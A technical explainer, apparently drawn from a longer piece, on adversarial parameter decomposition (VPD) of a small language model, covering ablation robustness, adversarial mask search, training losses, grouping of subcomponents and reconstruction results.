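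The full condition excludes the table because the condition allows the part for one data point to be on while the network processes another. On the input $x_1$, the set $T$ may contain both $\theta_{x_1}$ and $\theta_{x_2}$. The choice of $\theta_{x_2}$ did not depend on $x_1$, so $\theta_{x_1} + \theta_{x_2}$ will generally give the wrong output. The only combinations certain to work on $x_1$ are the two special corners, $\theta_{x_1}$ alone and all the parts together.

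Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) address a related problem for classifiers in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*. They note that a decomposition could match the original's behaviour with components that are near copies of the whole network, so their definition also limits the size of each component and the overlap between any two. Those limits would not rule out a lookup table, whose parts can be small and distinct. Protection against a lookup table would have to come from the inputs, because the definition compares the original and decomposed models across the whole region near the decision boundary, where a small change to the input can flip the predicted class. Bushnaq and colleagues instead vary the masks, which can expose a spurious part even on inputs where the decomposition already matches the original perfectly.

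### Three copying directions in a plane

The same failure occurs with an identity matrix small enough to check by hand. In SPD, a copying operation could not be split into too many full-strength copiers because, by the trace argument, they could not sum to the identity. VPD removes this obstacle by adding a remainder that makes up the difference between the sum of any set of parts and the weights.

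Take a network that copies its two-dimensional input, so $W=I$, and suppose its inputs are always unit vectors at 0, 60 or 120 degrees:

$$v_0=(1,0),\qquad v_{60}=\big(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big),\qquad v_{120}=\big(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big).$$

A spurious decomposition has one copier for each input: $A=v_0v_0^\top$, $B=v_{60}v_{60}^\top$ and $C=v_{120}v_{120}^\top$. They sum to $\tfrac32 I$, so the remainder is $-\tfrac12 I$. Each copier is marked as important only on its own input.

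On $v_0$, A returns exactly $(1,0)$, which is correct, so the importance mask gives no error. But B also adds $(0.25, 0.43)$, C adds $(0.25,-0.43)$ and the remainder adds $(-0.5, 0)$. These three contributions each have length 0.5 and point 120 degrees apart, so they cancel when all three parts are on.

| Parts on besides A | Output | Length of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | $(1,\,0)$ | 0 |
| B | $(1.25,\,0.43)$ | 0.5 |
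| C | $(1.25,\,-0.43)$ | 0.5 |
| Remainder | $(0.5,\,0)$ | 0.5 |
| B and C | $(1.5,\,0)$ | 0.5 |
| B and remainder | $(0.75,\,0.43)$ | 0.5 |
| C and remainder | $(0.75,\,-0.43)$ | 0.5 |
| B, C and remainder | $(1,\,0)$ | 0 |

Six of the eight mask settings give an output that is wrong by half the length of the input. With partial masks, the error is zero only when all three masks are equal. If the masks are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, each has a variance of $\tfrac1{12}$, so the mean squared error is $3\times\tfrac1{12}\times0.5^2=0.0625$ and the root-mean-square error is 0.25. The other two inputs give the same figures by symmetry. Even random masks therefore easily reveal this decomposition's errors.

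An alternative split has one part that copies the first coordinate and another that copies the second. It needs one part on $v_0$ and two on each of the other inputs, for a total of five, while the copiers need only three. A method that counted parts and tested only the importance mask would therefore select the copiers. But the alternative split has no error under any permitted mask. On $v_0$ the second part's input is zero, so its mask makes no difference, and on the other inputs both parts are important, so their masks are fixed.

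Training can't make the copiers robust to ablation by raising their importances. The remainder always has importance 0, so it can be turned off, and the output on $v_0$ is then $(1.5,0)$ even if A, B and C are all fully on. Shrinking every copier to two thirds of its strength removes the remainder, because the three then sum to the identity. But A alone now returns only two thirds of $v_0$, so every input needs all three parts, and the total rises from three to nine.

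The honest split passes, but so does another. In this second split, one part writes $v_0$ and reads a direction perpendicular to $v_{60}$, and the other writes $v_{60}$ and reads a direction perpendicular to $v_0$. With the right lengths, the two parts sum to the identity, and the three inputs need one, one and two parts respectively. This split is just as robust as the honest one and uses slightly fewer parts in total across the inputs. Robustness therefore rules out the copiers but does not determine which of the remaining decompositions is right.

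Ablation robustness rules out any split in which each input needs only one part. Because this network is linear, a part that is unimportant on an input must output exactly zero there, or its mask would change the network's output. A part that was important only on $v_0$ would have to output zero on both $v_{60}$ and $v_{120}$. Those two vectors span the plane, so the part would output zero on every input, including $v_0$.

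### Why robust parts resist feature splitting

The copiers are a small case of feature splitting, which sparse autoencoders and transcoders tend to show when they have more entries. Splitting can improve both sparsity and reconstruction, so the training loss encourages it. At the extreme, it produces the lookup table again, with one entry per data point.

The standard training of these tools does not discourage splitting a mechanism into narrow entries, because it runs each input with a single setting in which unselected entries contribute nothing. A narrow entry for one context only has to work alongside its neighbours when the tool selects them too. With stochastic or adversarial masks, it also has to work alongside neighbours that were not selected. If VPD split a two-dimensional mechanism into many narrow subcomponents, the masks would turn on many of the supposedly unimportant ones,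 and the result would be too large and point in the wrong direction. Training can reduce that error by making those subcomponents important, but this incurs a larger penalty than leaving the mechanism in two parts.

Robust parts can still outnumber dimensions. In the pentagon network, the four parts for inactive features read zero, so they can be masked by any amount. The three copiers also write to two dimensions, but they are not robust because they read overlapping directions and respond to each other's inputs.

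SPD split the 50-neuron network's output matrix when the importance penalty was strong, which seemed to contradict this argument. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues attribute most of this splitting to a flaw in SPD's version of the sigmoid, which let importances, and therefore masks, fall slightly below zero. A negative mask flips the sign of a subcomponent and is outside the range that the condition allows. The spurious splitting largely disappeared when they stopped masks from going below zero. Supplying more subcomponents also did not increase the number that VPD used in their language model.

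### Merging explanations by taking unions

Researchers usually study a network one prompt at a time, but they would like to build up from single prompts to an account of the whole. Robustness gives them a way to start. Suppose the parts in $S_1$ explain the output on $x_1$ and those in $S_2$ explain the output on $x_2$. If the decomposition is robust, one set of weights will do for both:

$$f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\sum_{c\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_c\Big)\approx f(x_1\,|\,\theta),\qquad f\Big(x_2\,\Big|\sum_{c\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_c\Big)\approx f(x_2\,|\,\theta).$$

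This follows from the condition. The union contains $S_1$, so it is one of the permitted sets on $x_1$, and it is permitted on $x_2$ for the same reason. The same argument holds for any number of prompts, and the errors don't accumulate. If every permitted set gives an output within some tolerance of the original, so does every union.

The copiers fail here too. The explanation of $v_0$ is A and the explanation of $v_{60}$ is B. Each is exact on its own, but together they turn $(1,0)$ into $(1.25,0.43)$ instead of copying it. Checking each explanation separately would not reveal this error. With the honest split, the union of the explanations contains both parts and copies every input exactly.

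Bushnaq and colleagues propose combining explanations of single data points into accounts of narrow behaviours, such as closing brackets or predicting pronouns, and then combining those into accounts of broader ones. The union of the parts in these explanations shows only which parts are enough for a set of inputs. Researchers would still have to work out how the parts interact, and a union over a wide enough range of text will contain most of the network. Bushnaq and colleagues are also unsure whether their decomposition is robust enough to combine explanations this way, mainly because no one knows how much robustness that requires in practice.

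### How much robustness is too much

Requiring complete robustness would also exclude some decompositions that seem reasonable. Bushnaq and colleagues show this with theoretical models of circuits in superposition, in which a network contains more circuits than neurons and uses only a few of the circuits on any input. Each idle circuit adds a little interference, but the signs of these contributions are unrelated, so they mostly cancel and the network works well.

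An adversary can undo the cancellation by keeping only the contributions of one sign, as in the earlier example of 1,000 small effects. If $n$ idle circuits each contribute $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, keeping one sign raises the total from about $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ to about $\varepsilon n/2$, so the problem is worse in larger networks. To pass the strict condition, the decomposition would have to mark many idle circuits as important on almost every input, so the importances would no longer show which circuits the input uses.

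Interference also caused the copiers to fail, but there a single bad mask harms every input. If the remainder is off and everything else is on, all three outputs are 50% too long. In the superposition models, the signs of the interference change from one input to the next, so a mask tuned to one input does little damage on another. Bushnaq and colleagues want to penalise systematic defects like the copiers' and tolerate the rest, so when they evaluate VPD, they make the adversary use the same values of $r$ for every input in a batch.

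They illustrate the distinction with an edit meant to erase some of a model's biology knowledge. The researcher removes a few parts that are important only in biology texts. Outside biology, the edited model should behave as before. The removed parts are very unlikely to match the interference pattern of some unrelated input, and if they did, the model would probably misbehave only on that input. But if the decomposition had a systematic flaw, the same edit could disrupt the model's behavior on many texts unrelated to biology.

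Their answer to how much robustness is enough is therefore practical, and they admit that it is not fully satisfying. A decomposition is good enough if the ablations researchers are likely to perform, on the inputs they are likely to use, are unlikely to cause problems. On this view, the idle circuits play a small part in the computation, but it matters only for extremely rare combinations of masks and inputs. Leaving them out gives a description that is mostly faithful and far shorter.

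This is reasonable for a single edit, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold for decompositions, and different uses could need very different amounts of robustness. Merging explanations is a demanding use, because a large union switches on many parts that are unimportant for any one prompt. Those parts are included because other prompts need them, so they aren't a random selection. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that future adversaries could focus on combinations of parts that are important on other inputs in the batch. This would test the decomposition under conditions much closer to how researchers hope to use it.

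The condition may also be too strict because SPD and VPD test rank-one subcomponents, while a mechanism may consist of several. Separate subcomponents have masks that vary independently, but subcomponents grouped into one component share a mask. Suppose that parts A and B from the undecided model always work as a unit. With a shared mask, their effects cancel at every setting and the prediction stays at 50%. The component is therefore unimportant on that input, even though A and B are each important when tested separately.

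Grouping can only relax the test, because if several parts are removable in every combination, their sum is removable too, but the reverse isn't always true. In the copying network, giving B, C and the remainder a single mask would combine them into $I-v_0v_0^\top$, which is the second part of the honest split. Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents only after training, so their losses are stricter than they need to be for components. They don't know whether this causes real problems. If it does, they suggest finding the groups during training and using them to choose the masks.

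### Circuits from learned masks

Robustness is also relevant to circuit discovery, an older line of work that searches for the small part of a network that produces a particular behaviour, such as completing one type of sentence. Some methods give each neuron, head or connection a mask and train the masks to remove as much as possible while preserving the behaviour. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, for example, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues treated circuit discovery as an optimisation problem over the connections in a network.

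These masks resemble causal importances, but they are used differently. In the mask-learning methods that Bushnaq and colleagues discuss, the learned mask is itself the ablation, so training tests only one setting of the removed parts. In VPD, the importance sets the lower end of a range, and training tests settings from across that range. Bushnaq and colleagues think it very unlikely that circuits from learned masks would survive adversarial ablation, or even partly restoring the parts that the mask removed. They also note that the older methods learn one mask for a whole set of inputs and work with the network's existing units. Methods that replace activations also require choosing a replacement for a removed unit's activation, such as zero or its average, which isn't necessary when removing part of the weights.

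Bushnaq and colleagues' own decomposition provides the best evidence for their concern. On the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They kept the subcomponents fixed and learned new importances for this one prediction, using the importances directly as masks. This left six subcomponents, which gave "her" a probability of 0.895. Random masks on the other subcomponents raised it to 0.969, but after only four steps of a search for damaging masks, it fell below 0.0005. Training with random masks did little better. It kept 14 subcomponents, which failed the same test.

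The six subcomponents are meaningful, since with the same six on, the model also predicts "her" in "The lady lost her crown". They are enough to produce the word, but they omit whatever normally limits competing predictions. Their high score is a warning sign, because a faithful account of the model should reproduce its uncertainty as well as its top prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a large fraction of published circuits have the same weakness. They are extrapolating from their own pruned examples, since they did not run the adversarial test on other researchers' circuits.

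Work on weight-sparse models provides some independent evidence of a similar problem. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models with most weights fixed at zero, then pruned them to isolate the circuit for each of several simple tasks. The circuits often contained neurons that matched natural concepts, with a few connections that were easy to interpret. A later post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the main results but presented evidence that these pruned circuits, though easy to read, do not reflect the computation the model actually performs.

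Circuit researchers have also begun to replace the single test with a guarantee over a range of values. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verification, which proves that a property holds for every value in a continuous region. It finds circuits that provably keep working for all inputs in such a region, and for all replacement values in a region for the activations outside the circuit. This is similar to requiring the same output for every $r$, but it uses a proof where VPD searches for bad cases. In the paper's experiments, the guarantees were substantially stronger than those from sampling.

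## Training against worst-case ablations

VPD (adVersarial Parameter Decomposition) runs two optimisers at once. One trains the subcomponents and their causal importances, as in SPD. The other searches for permitted masks that damage the output as much as possible, and the first trains against the masks this search finds. VPD does not try to prove that every permitted mask is harmless. The V is capitalised in the name because an earlier method already used the acronym APD.

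Bushnaq and colleagues added the search because random masks proved too weak outside toy networks. When they trained with random masks alone, a search could still find masks that did worse than random ones.

### Searching for a damaging mask

Bushnaq and colleagues call the number $r$ in a subcomponent's mask, $m=g+(1-g)\,r$, its source. SPD draws the sources at random, while the adversary in VPD adjusts them to make the loss as large as it can:

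$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\max_{r}\;\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}D\big(f(x_b\,|\,W),\,f(x_b\,|\,W'(r))\big).$$

Here $B$ is the number of sequences in a batch. The search uses projected gradient ascent. Each step runs the masked network, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each source, and moves every source in the direction that raises the loss. It then clips any source that has left the range from 0 to 1, which keeps every mask between $g$ and 1. The search can't change the mask of a subcomponent with importance 1, but it can turn off the remainders, which also have sources.

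The three copiers from the previous section serve as a small example. On the input $v_0$, copier A is important, while B, C and the remainder are not, so their masks equal their sources. The loss is the squared length of the error, and each step moves a source by twice the gradient of the loss with respect to that source.

| Step | B | C | Remainder | Length of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
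| 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

Four steps are enough to reach one of the worst settings, in which both spare copiers are on and the remainder is off. Even with only three masks, the error at that setting is twice the root-mean-square error under random masks.

Gradient ascent can also fail to find a damaging mask that exists. If the three sources had started out equal, the contributions would have cancelled, the gradient would have been zero, and the search would have stayed at its starting point. A failed search is therefore only limited evidence that no damaging mask exists.

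### Sources that persist between batches

VPD keeps one set of sources throughout training and improves it a little on each batch, because running a long search at every training step would take too much computation. The first two updates on a batch are warm-up steps, which change only the sources. VPD then computes the full loss and uses it to train the subcomponents and to update the sources a third time.

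The updates use Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each number, with a learning rate of 0.01. An Adam update typically moves a number by about the learning rate, so three updates shift a source by about 0.03. At that rate, a source takes around 30 batches to cross its whole range. If the sources were reset on every batch, they would barely leave their starting values.

Every subcomponent has a separate source at each of the 512 positions in each of the 64 sequences in a batch. There are about 1.3 billion sources in total, including those for the remainders. Each source keeps its place in the batch while the text changes, so the source for position 200 of the tenth sequence applies to a token from an unrelated text at the next step. This should favour masks that do damage on many texts over masks tuned to the interference in one text, though the three updates allow some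 tuning to the current batch.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe this scheme as efficient but not principled. Because the subcomponents and the sources change together, training could in theory trap the sources at a poor local maximum, where the adversarial loss would be low but mean very little. For evaluation, they therefore start a new search on every batch, take more steps, and share each source across all the sequences in the batch. As a rule of thumb, they keep the number of steps times the learning rate near 2. A 20-step search would use a rate of 0.1 and a 200-step search a rate of 0.01, so the longer search makes finer adjustments.

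### Masking a random subset of the matrices

SPD's two reconstruction losses worked better together than either did alone because they tested more varied ablations. But the layerwise loss masks one matrix at a time, so it needs a separate run of the network for each matrix, or 24 runs for this language model.

VPD replaces both with a subset reconstruction loss that needs only one run. For each token position, it picks a number $k$ between 1 and 24 at random, chooses $k$ of the matrices, and masks only those. The other matrices keep their original weights at that position. The probability of masking just one matrix is 1 in 24, as is the probability of masking all 24, so each case occurs at about 1,365 positions in a batch of 32,768. Christensen and Smith had used a similar loss on GPT-2 small, with random subsets of layers.

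The adversarial loss uses the same kind of random subset during training. This weakens the adversary somewhat, because a source has no effect at positions where its matrix is unmasked. On average, nearly half of the sources have no effect at a given step.

### The five losses

The full training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VPD}}=\beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}+\beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{stoch}}+\beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}}+\beta_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}}+\beta_5\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}.$$

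| Loss | Coefficient | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | 0.5 | Keeps the output close to the original under the most damaging masks found |
| Stochastic reconstruction | 0.5 | Keeps the output close under random masks |
| Importance minimality | 0.0002 | Keeps the number of important subcomponents per token low |
| Frequency minimality | 0.0001 | Separates mechanisms that have merged into one subcomponent |
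| Remainder size | 10,000,000 | Keeps the subcomponents' sum close to the original weights |

The adversarial loss is stricter, but Bushnaq and colleagues found that the stochastic loss still helps, mainly by keeping training from stalling early on. It also keeps training from concentrating on worst-case masks at the expense of average ones. At the end of training, the KL divergence was 0.57 under the persistent adversarial masks and 0.24 under random ones.

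Training penalizes the remainders because the reconstruction losses are imperfect and a remainder can have any rank, so it could contain a complicated computation. In theory, the reconstruction losses would make this penalty unnecessary. The penalty is the mean squared entry of the remainders. It finished at 0.0000024, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.0015 per weight. Because its coefficient is so large, the penalty still made up about 24 of the final total loss of 24.62.

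Some remainder is probably unavoidable in the query and key matrices. These are 768 by 768, but each received only 512 subcomponents, whose sum can't have a rank above 512. The other matrices received at least as many subcomponents as their larger dimension: 1,024 for each value and output matrix, 3,072 for each up matrix and 3,584 for each down matrix.

### Charging more for frequent use

The frequency penalty deals with mergers of unrelated parts, such as two subcomponents that share a write vector. Let $s_c$ be the total importance of subcomponent $c$ over a batch, with each importance raised to the power $p$. If the importances are all 0 or 1, $s_c$ is the number of tokens that need the subcomponent. With $T$ positions in each sequence,

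$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}}=\frac{1}{BT}\sum_c s_c,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}}=\frac{1}{BT}\sum_c s_c\log_2(1+s_c).$$

Suppose that one subcomponent contains two mechanisms, each needed on 100 tokens in the batch, with no token needing both. Importance minimality sees no difference between merging and separating them, because the total is 200 either way. The frequency penalty, leaving out the division by $BT$, is

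$$200\log_2 201\approx 1{,}530$$

for the merged part and

$$2\times 100\log_2 101\approx 1{,}332$$

for two separate parts. Halving the number of tokens takes about 1 off the logarithm, so separation saves roughly one unit for each of the 200 tokens.

When the mechanisms overlap, the reduction in the frequency penalty from splitting them has to be weighed against the importance penalty. With VPD's coefficients, the frequency term has half the weight of the importance term, so the total penalty is about 866 for the two separate parts and 965 for the merged part. If some tokens needed both mechanisms, the merged part would be important on fewer than 200 tokens, and its penalty would be the lower of the two once about 18 tokens were shared. The penalty therefore favors separating mechanisms that rarely occur together, but not those that often do.

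Together, the two terms give the penalty for using a subcomponent on a more or less typical token. This penalty is 1.5 if the subcomponent is needed on only one token in the batch and 8.5 if it is needed on every token. Without the reconstruction losses, which counteract feature splitting, the penalty would favor splitting any frequently used subcomponent, even one that performs a single general operation.

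Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical case, called ping pong superposition, in which the frequency penalty is necessary. It fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers 21 neurons wide, with only one circuit active at a time. The circuits come in groups of eight that share the same source or target neurons, so the sum of each group is a rank-one matrix. That sum is important exactly when one of its eight circuits is. Importance minimality therefore does not favor 64 separate subcomponents over eight merged ones. If each circuit were needed on 100 tokens, the frequency penalty would be about 7,717 for a merged group and 5,327 for its eight separate circuits.

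Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this formula mostly by trial and error, but they also offer an argument from description length. Storing a subcomponent with limited precision introduces a small error, which does harm each time the network uses the subcomponent. A subcomponent used twice as often therefore has to be stored more precisely to keep the total harm fixed, and the number of extra bits grows with the logarithm of its frequency. Adding up those bits over every use gives a penalty of the form $s\log_2 s$. The argument assumes that an error of a given size does equal harm in every subcomponent, which is unlikely to be true of a real network. They do not claim that the penalty is the best measure of simplicity, and they say the field lacks a general measure.

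### The network that predicts causal importance

Each of SPD's importance functions took a single number as input. VPD instead uses one large transformer for all the subcomponents. At each token position, the transformer receives the input vector of each of the original network's 24 weight matrices, rescaled to a standard size, for a total of 27,648 numbers. A linear map reduces these to 2,048, eight transformer layers process the result, and a final linear map produces 38,912 scores, one for each subcomponent.

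These dimensions give the importance network about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the language model it helps to decompose. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend giving the network between half and twice as many layers as the language model, and a wider residual stream to fit all the activations, though they have not explored these choices much.

Unlike the language model, the importance network attends in both directions, so the score at one token can depend on later tokens. This makes sense for attention, since a key or value matters only if some later position uses it. But it also gives the importance network access to the tokens that the language model is about to predict, so it could in principle encode the correct predictions in its choice of masks.

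The reconstruction losses limit this risk. VPD never trains directly on importance masks, which turn off all the unimportant subcomponents together. Bushnaq and colleagues found that including these masks in the loss makes near-perfect reconstruction under them trivial, but the subcomponents may not capture any more of the original computation. Random and adversarial masks make any such code unreliable because they can turn unimportant subcomponents back on.

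As in SPD, a hard sigmoid turns the scores into importances, and it needs a slight leak so that a subcomponent whose importance reaches 0 can recover. VPD uses two leaky versions, one for each side of the range:

- For the masks, the value is exactly the clipped one, but training passes back 1% of the gradient when the score is at or below 0. It does so only if the gradient would raise the score, since otherwise the score could keep falling indefinitely.
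- For the importance and frequency penalties, the function keeps a slope of 0.01 above 1, so a score of 1.5 counts as 1.005. The penalties can then still bring down a score that has risen too high.

In SPD, the lower leak changed the value as well as the gradient, so a score of −0.3 became an importance of −0.003. This caused the negative masks described in the previous section.

### Annealing and tuning

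Both penalties use the exponent $p$ from SPD's importance loss. A low exponent comes closer to counting the important subcomponents, but training is easier with a high one. VPD starts at $p=2$ and lowers it steadily to 0.4 over its 400,000 steps. The penalty for an importance of 0.1 rises from 0.01 to about 0.40, while the penalty for an importance of 1 stays at 1. As a result, the number of important subcomponents starts high and falls during training. Early on, the importance loss is a better guide to the final number than the current count is.

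Before the main run, the read and write vectors are trained for 400 steps to add up to the original weights. The main run then trains everything together on batches of 64 sequences.

For decomposing other models, Bushnaq and colleagues recommend judging a run mainly by its reconstruction loss under freshly optimised adversarial masks and by its L0, the average number of subcomponents with non-zero importance per token. They compare L0 with the rank of the original matrices, which is typically 768 for this model's MLP matrices, because a decomposition that needs nearly that many subcomponents has simplified very little.

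The importance coefficient is one of the most sensitive settings. Setting it too high makes the decomposition collapse and reproduce the output poorly, while setting it too low leaves too many subcomponents important at once. The ordinary learning rate and the adversary's also tend to need a lot of tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest starting the frequency coefficient at half the importance coefficient. If the frequency coefficient is too low, the decomposition tends to have fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated roles. Raising it increases the pressure for sparsity, so the importance coefficient may have to be lowered.

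The other settings need less careful tuning. The remainder coefficient can be raised tenfold at a time until the subcomponents alone, all fully on, reproduce the output almost exactly. Supplying more subcomponents than the network needs, up to about twice as many, works best. After a trial run, there is usually a sharp gap in average importance between the subcomponents in use and the rest, which indicates how many the next run needs.

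This procedure is workable, but researchers must use their judgement to choose the settings because the definition of ablation robustness doesn't determine them. The balance between L0 and the adversarial loss, for example, depends on the coefficients they choose.

### What adversarial training changes

To isolate the effect of the adversarial loss, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second decomposition of the same language model without it, using an otherwise identical configuration. They compared the cross-entropy loss of the two decompositions at different values of the source $r$. The adversarially trained decomposition had a much lower loss when $r$ was small.

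When the sources are small, the masks are close to the causal importances, and nearly all the unimportant subcomponents are off together. Random sampling almost never produces such masks. If 1,000 subcomponents are unimportant at a position, the chance that all their random sources fall below 0.1 is $10^{-1000}$. Their average strength is close to one half on virtually every draw, so training with random masks mostly tests the output with the unimportant subcomponents at about half strength. A small shared effect that is tolerable at half strength can double when the subcomponents are fully off. Where KL divergence grows with the square of the deviation, it would then be about four times as large.

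The result matters because researchers want to explain an output using only the important parts, which means setting the others to zero. SPD was designed to allow this, but its random masks gave it little direct training with those parts at zero. However, the comparison uses one run of each kind, and it varies the overall size of the sources, which is a simpler test than a new adversarial search against each decomposition.

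### Grouping subcomponents by description length

After training, Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents into components based on how often they are important at the same token position. They first round every importance above 0.01 up to 1 and the rest down to 0. A group counts as important whenever any of its members is.

The algorithm looks for the grouping with the shortest description. With $k$ groups, naming one of them takes $\log_2 k$ bits. If group $i$ is important on $s_i$ tokens and contains $R_i$ subcomponents, the cost is

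$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\,(\log_2 k+\alpha R_i).$$

The first term penalises the length of the list of groups used on each token, and larger groups reduce it because they make the list shorter. The second term penalises the subcomponents that a researcher has to inspect. Smaller groups reduce this penalty, since a large group includes members that the token doesn't need. The number $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

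In a decomposition with 10,000 groups, naming a group takes about 13.3 bits. If two subcomponents are each important on 100 tokens and share 90 of them, describing them separately takes $200(13.3+\alpha)$ bits. The merged group is important on 110 tokens and takes $110(13.3+2\alpha)$ bits, which is fewer as long as $\alpha$ is below about 60. If the two shared only 50 tokens, $\alpha$ would have to be below about 6.6. The choice of $\alpha$ therefore sets how often two equally frequent subcomponents must occur together before they merge.

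The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time. Always choosing the merge with the lowest objective value could lead to a poor final grouping, so it chooses at random with a strong preference for low values, and about 63% of its choices are among the five lowest. It continues until only one group remains, then goes back to the point at which further merging began to increase the objective.

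The algorithm only compares importances at the same position, so it can miss mechanisms that work across positions. In an induction head, for example, the relevant query and key subcomponents may never be important on the same token. Bushnaq and colleagues also did not tune $\alpha$ carefully. They made little use of the groups in their analysis, since most subcomponents were already interpretable individually.

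### Testing co-activation against other measures

Grouping by co-activation considers when the network needs each subcomponent but ignores what the subcomponent does. An alternative is to compare subcomponents' effects on the output. Mayner tested several such measures in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an unreviewed write-up for Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of the VPD team works. The main candidate was a Fisher measure, which uses gradients to compare how two subcomponents influence the model's predictions. Another was K-FAC, which also accounts for the inputs to each matrix.

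Mayner predicted in a preregistration that the Fisher measure would perform best. The test used 20 decompositions of toy networks with known mechanisms, 15 made with SPD and five with VPD, and varied only the grouping measure. The score was the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match with the known mechanisms and 0 for a match no better than chance.

| Measure | Average score |
|---|---|
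| Co-activation, using the importances as they are | 0.992 |
| Co-activation, importances rounded at 0.1 | 0.976 |
| Co-activation, importances rounded at 0.01 | 0.761 |
| K-FAC | 0.248 |
| Fisher | −0.012 |

The prediction clearly failed. K-FAC did better on the five VPD networks, scoring 0.80, but co-activation scored 0.97 on them. One of the three co-activation versions rounds importances at 0.01, the default in Bushnaq and colleagues' algorithm. It had the lowest average of the three, but the uncertainty is wide enough that it may be no worse than the others.

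These networks are close to an ideal case for co-activation, because each function has its own input and needs all its parts whenever that input is active. On 27 artificial decompositions where co-activation carried no useful information, it scored about 0, Fisher scored 0.36, and K-FAC scored 0.31. Mayner treats this result as a diagnostic of an artificial setting, not as a reason to prefer Fisher in general.

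Mayner also tested the groupings on the 67-million-parameter language model. No one knows the correct groups for this model, so he measured how much its predictions changed when different groupings compressed it to the same range of sizes. With 1,024 groups, co-activation changed the predictions less than K-FAC, Fisher or a third gradient-based measure, tangent-field. The original plan required the data splits to contain different documents, but the dataset doesn't record which document a sequence came from, so Mayner revised the protocol before computing any test results.

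Co-activation also found groups that mattered more than K-FAC's for closing brackets and choosing possessive pronouns. On the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", removing its selected groups lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.2, compared with 1.8 for K-FAC. Restoring only those groups recovered nearly all of the lost log-probability, while the K-FAC groups recovered almost none. But removing the co-activation groups also disturbed unrelated text more. These results show that co-activation finds parts the model needs for these predictions, but not that each group is a single mechanism, because larger or more general groups could produce the same results.

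## How well a decomposed language model matches the original

Bushnaq and colleagues trained the 67-million-parameter network themselves, using about 52 billion tokens over 100,000 steps. The text came from an uncopyrighted subset of the Pile, a large public collection. They then ran VPD on about 13 billion tokens from the same dataset. Most of the results below come from that single run.

### How many parts each token needs

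The run began with 38,912 subcomponents across the 24 matrices. At the end, 9,972 were alive, meaning that their mean causal importance was above $10^{-6}$. On average, 205 subcomponents have a causal importance above zero at a token position.

| Layer (numbered from 0) | Alive subcomponents | L0 per position | L0 as a share of alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
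| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| Total | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

These numbers are small for a network of this size. Each matrix can have a rank of up to 768, so a decomposition that ignored the input could need as many as 18,432 rank-one parts at every position. VPD needs about 205, or roughly 8.5 per matrix. Even if all 205 came from the larger MLP matrices, they would contain about 790,000 values, less than 3% of the 28 million weights that VPD decomposed.

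Layer 1 has fewer than a quarter as many alive subcomponents as layer 0, with only 15 in its query matrix. Layer 3 uses almost five times as many subcomponents per token as layer 1. Use also varies within a layer. In layer 1, one query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens and one key subcomponent on 99.8%, while most of the others are important on only a fraction of tokens.

A low L0 means little without accurate reconstruction, since the lookup table described earlier needs only one part per input. It also doesn't help separate mechanisms that are always in use. If every token needs two mechanisms in the same matrix, any two rank-one parts with the same sum as those mechanisms have the same L0, whether or not they match the individual mechanisms.

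### Loss under different masks

Bushnaq and colleagues tested how much of the network's performance the subcomponents capture. They left out the remainders and measured the cross-entropy loss on validation text for each of six ways of setting the masks. The third column of the table converts each loss into the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss.

| Masks | Loss | Equivalent even guess | Pretraining compute recovered |
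|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 15.0 tokens | 100% |
| All masks 1 ("unmasked") | 2.72 | 15.2 tokens | 82.4% |
| Stochastic masks | 2.84 | 17.1 tokens | 26.9% |
| 1 if importance is above 0, otherwise 0 | 2.94 | 18.9 tokens | 11.8% |
| 1 if importance is above 0.1, otherwise 0 | 2.95 | 19.1 tokens | 11.3% |
| Importance masks | 2.99 | 19.9 tokens | 9.4% |
| 1 if importance is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 3.02 | 20.5 tokens | 8.0% |

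The unmasked loss of 2.72 shows that the subcomponents add up to nearly the original weights and that little depends on the remainders. It isn't evidence that a few subcomponents are enough, because all 38,912 are on.

Turning down the unimportant subcomponents steadily raises the loss, from 2.72 with them fully on to 2.84 at about half strength on average and 2.94 with them fully off. Each one may have very little effect, but together they lower the loss by about 0.22.

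Importance masks do slightly worse, with a loss of 2.99, because they also weaken the subcomponents whose importance lies between 0 and 1. Restoring these to full strength lowers the loss to 2.94. Most of that benefit comes from subcomponents with importance above 0.1, since dropping those below 0.1 raises the loss by only 0.01.

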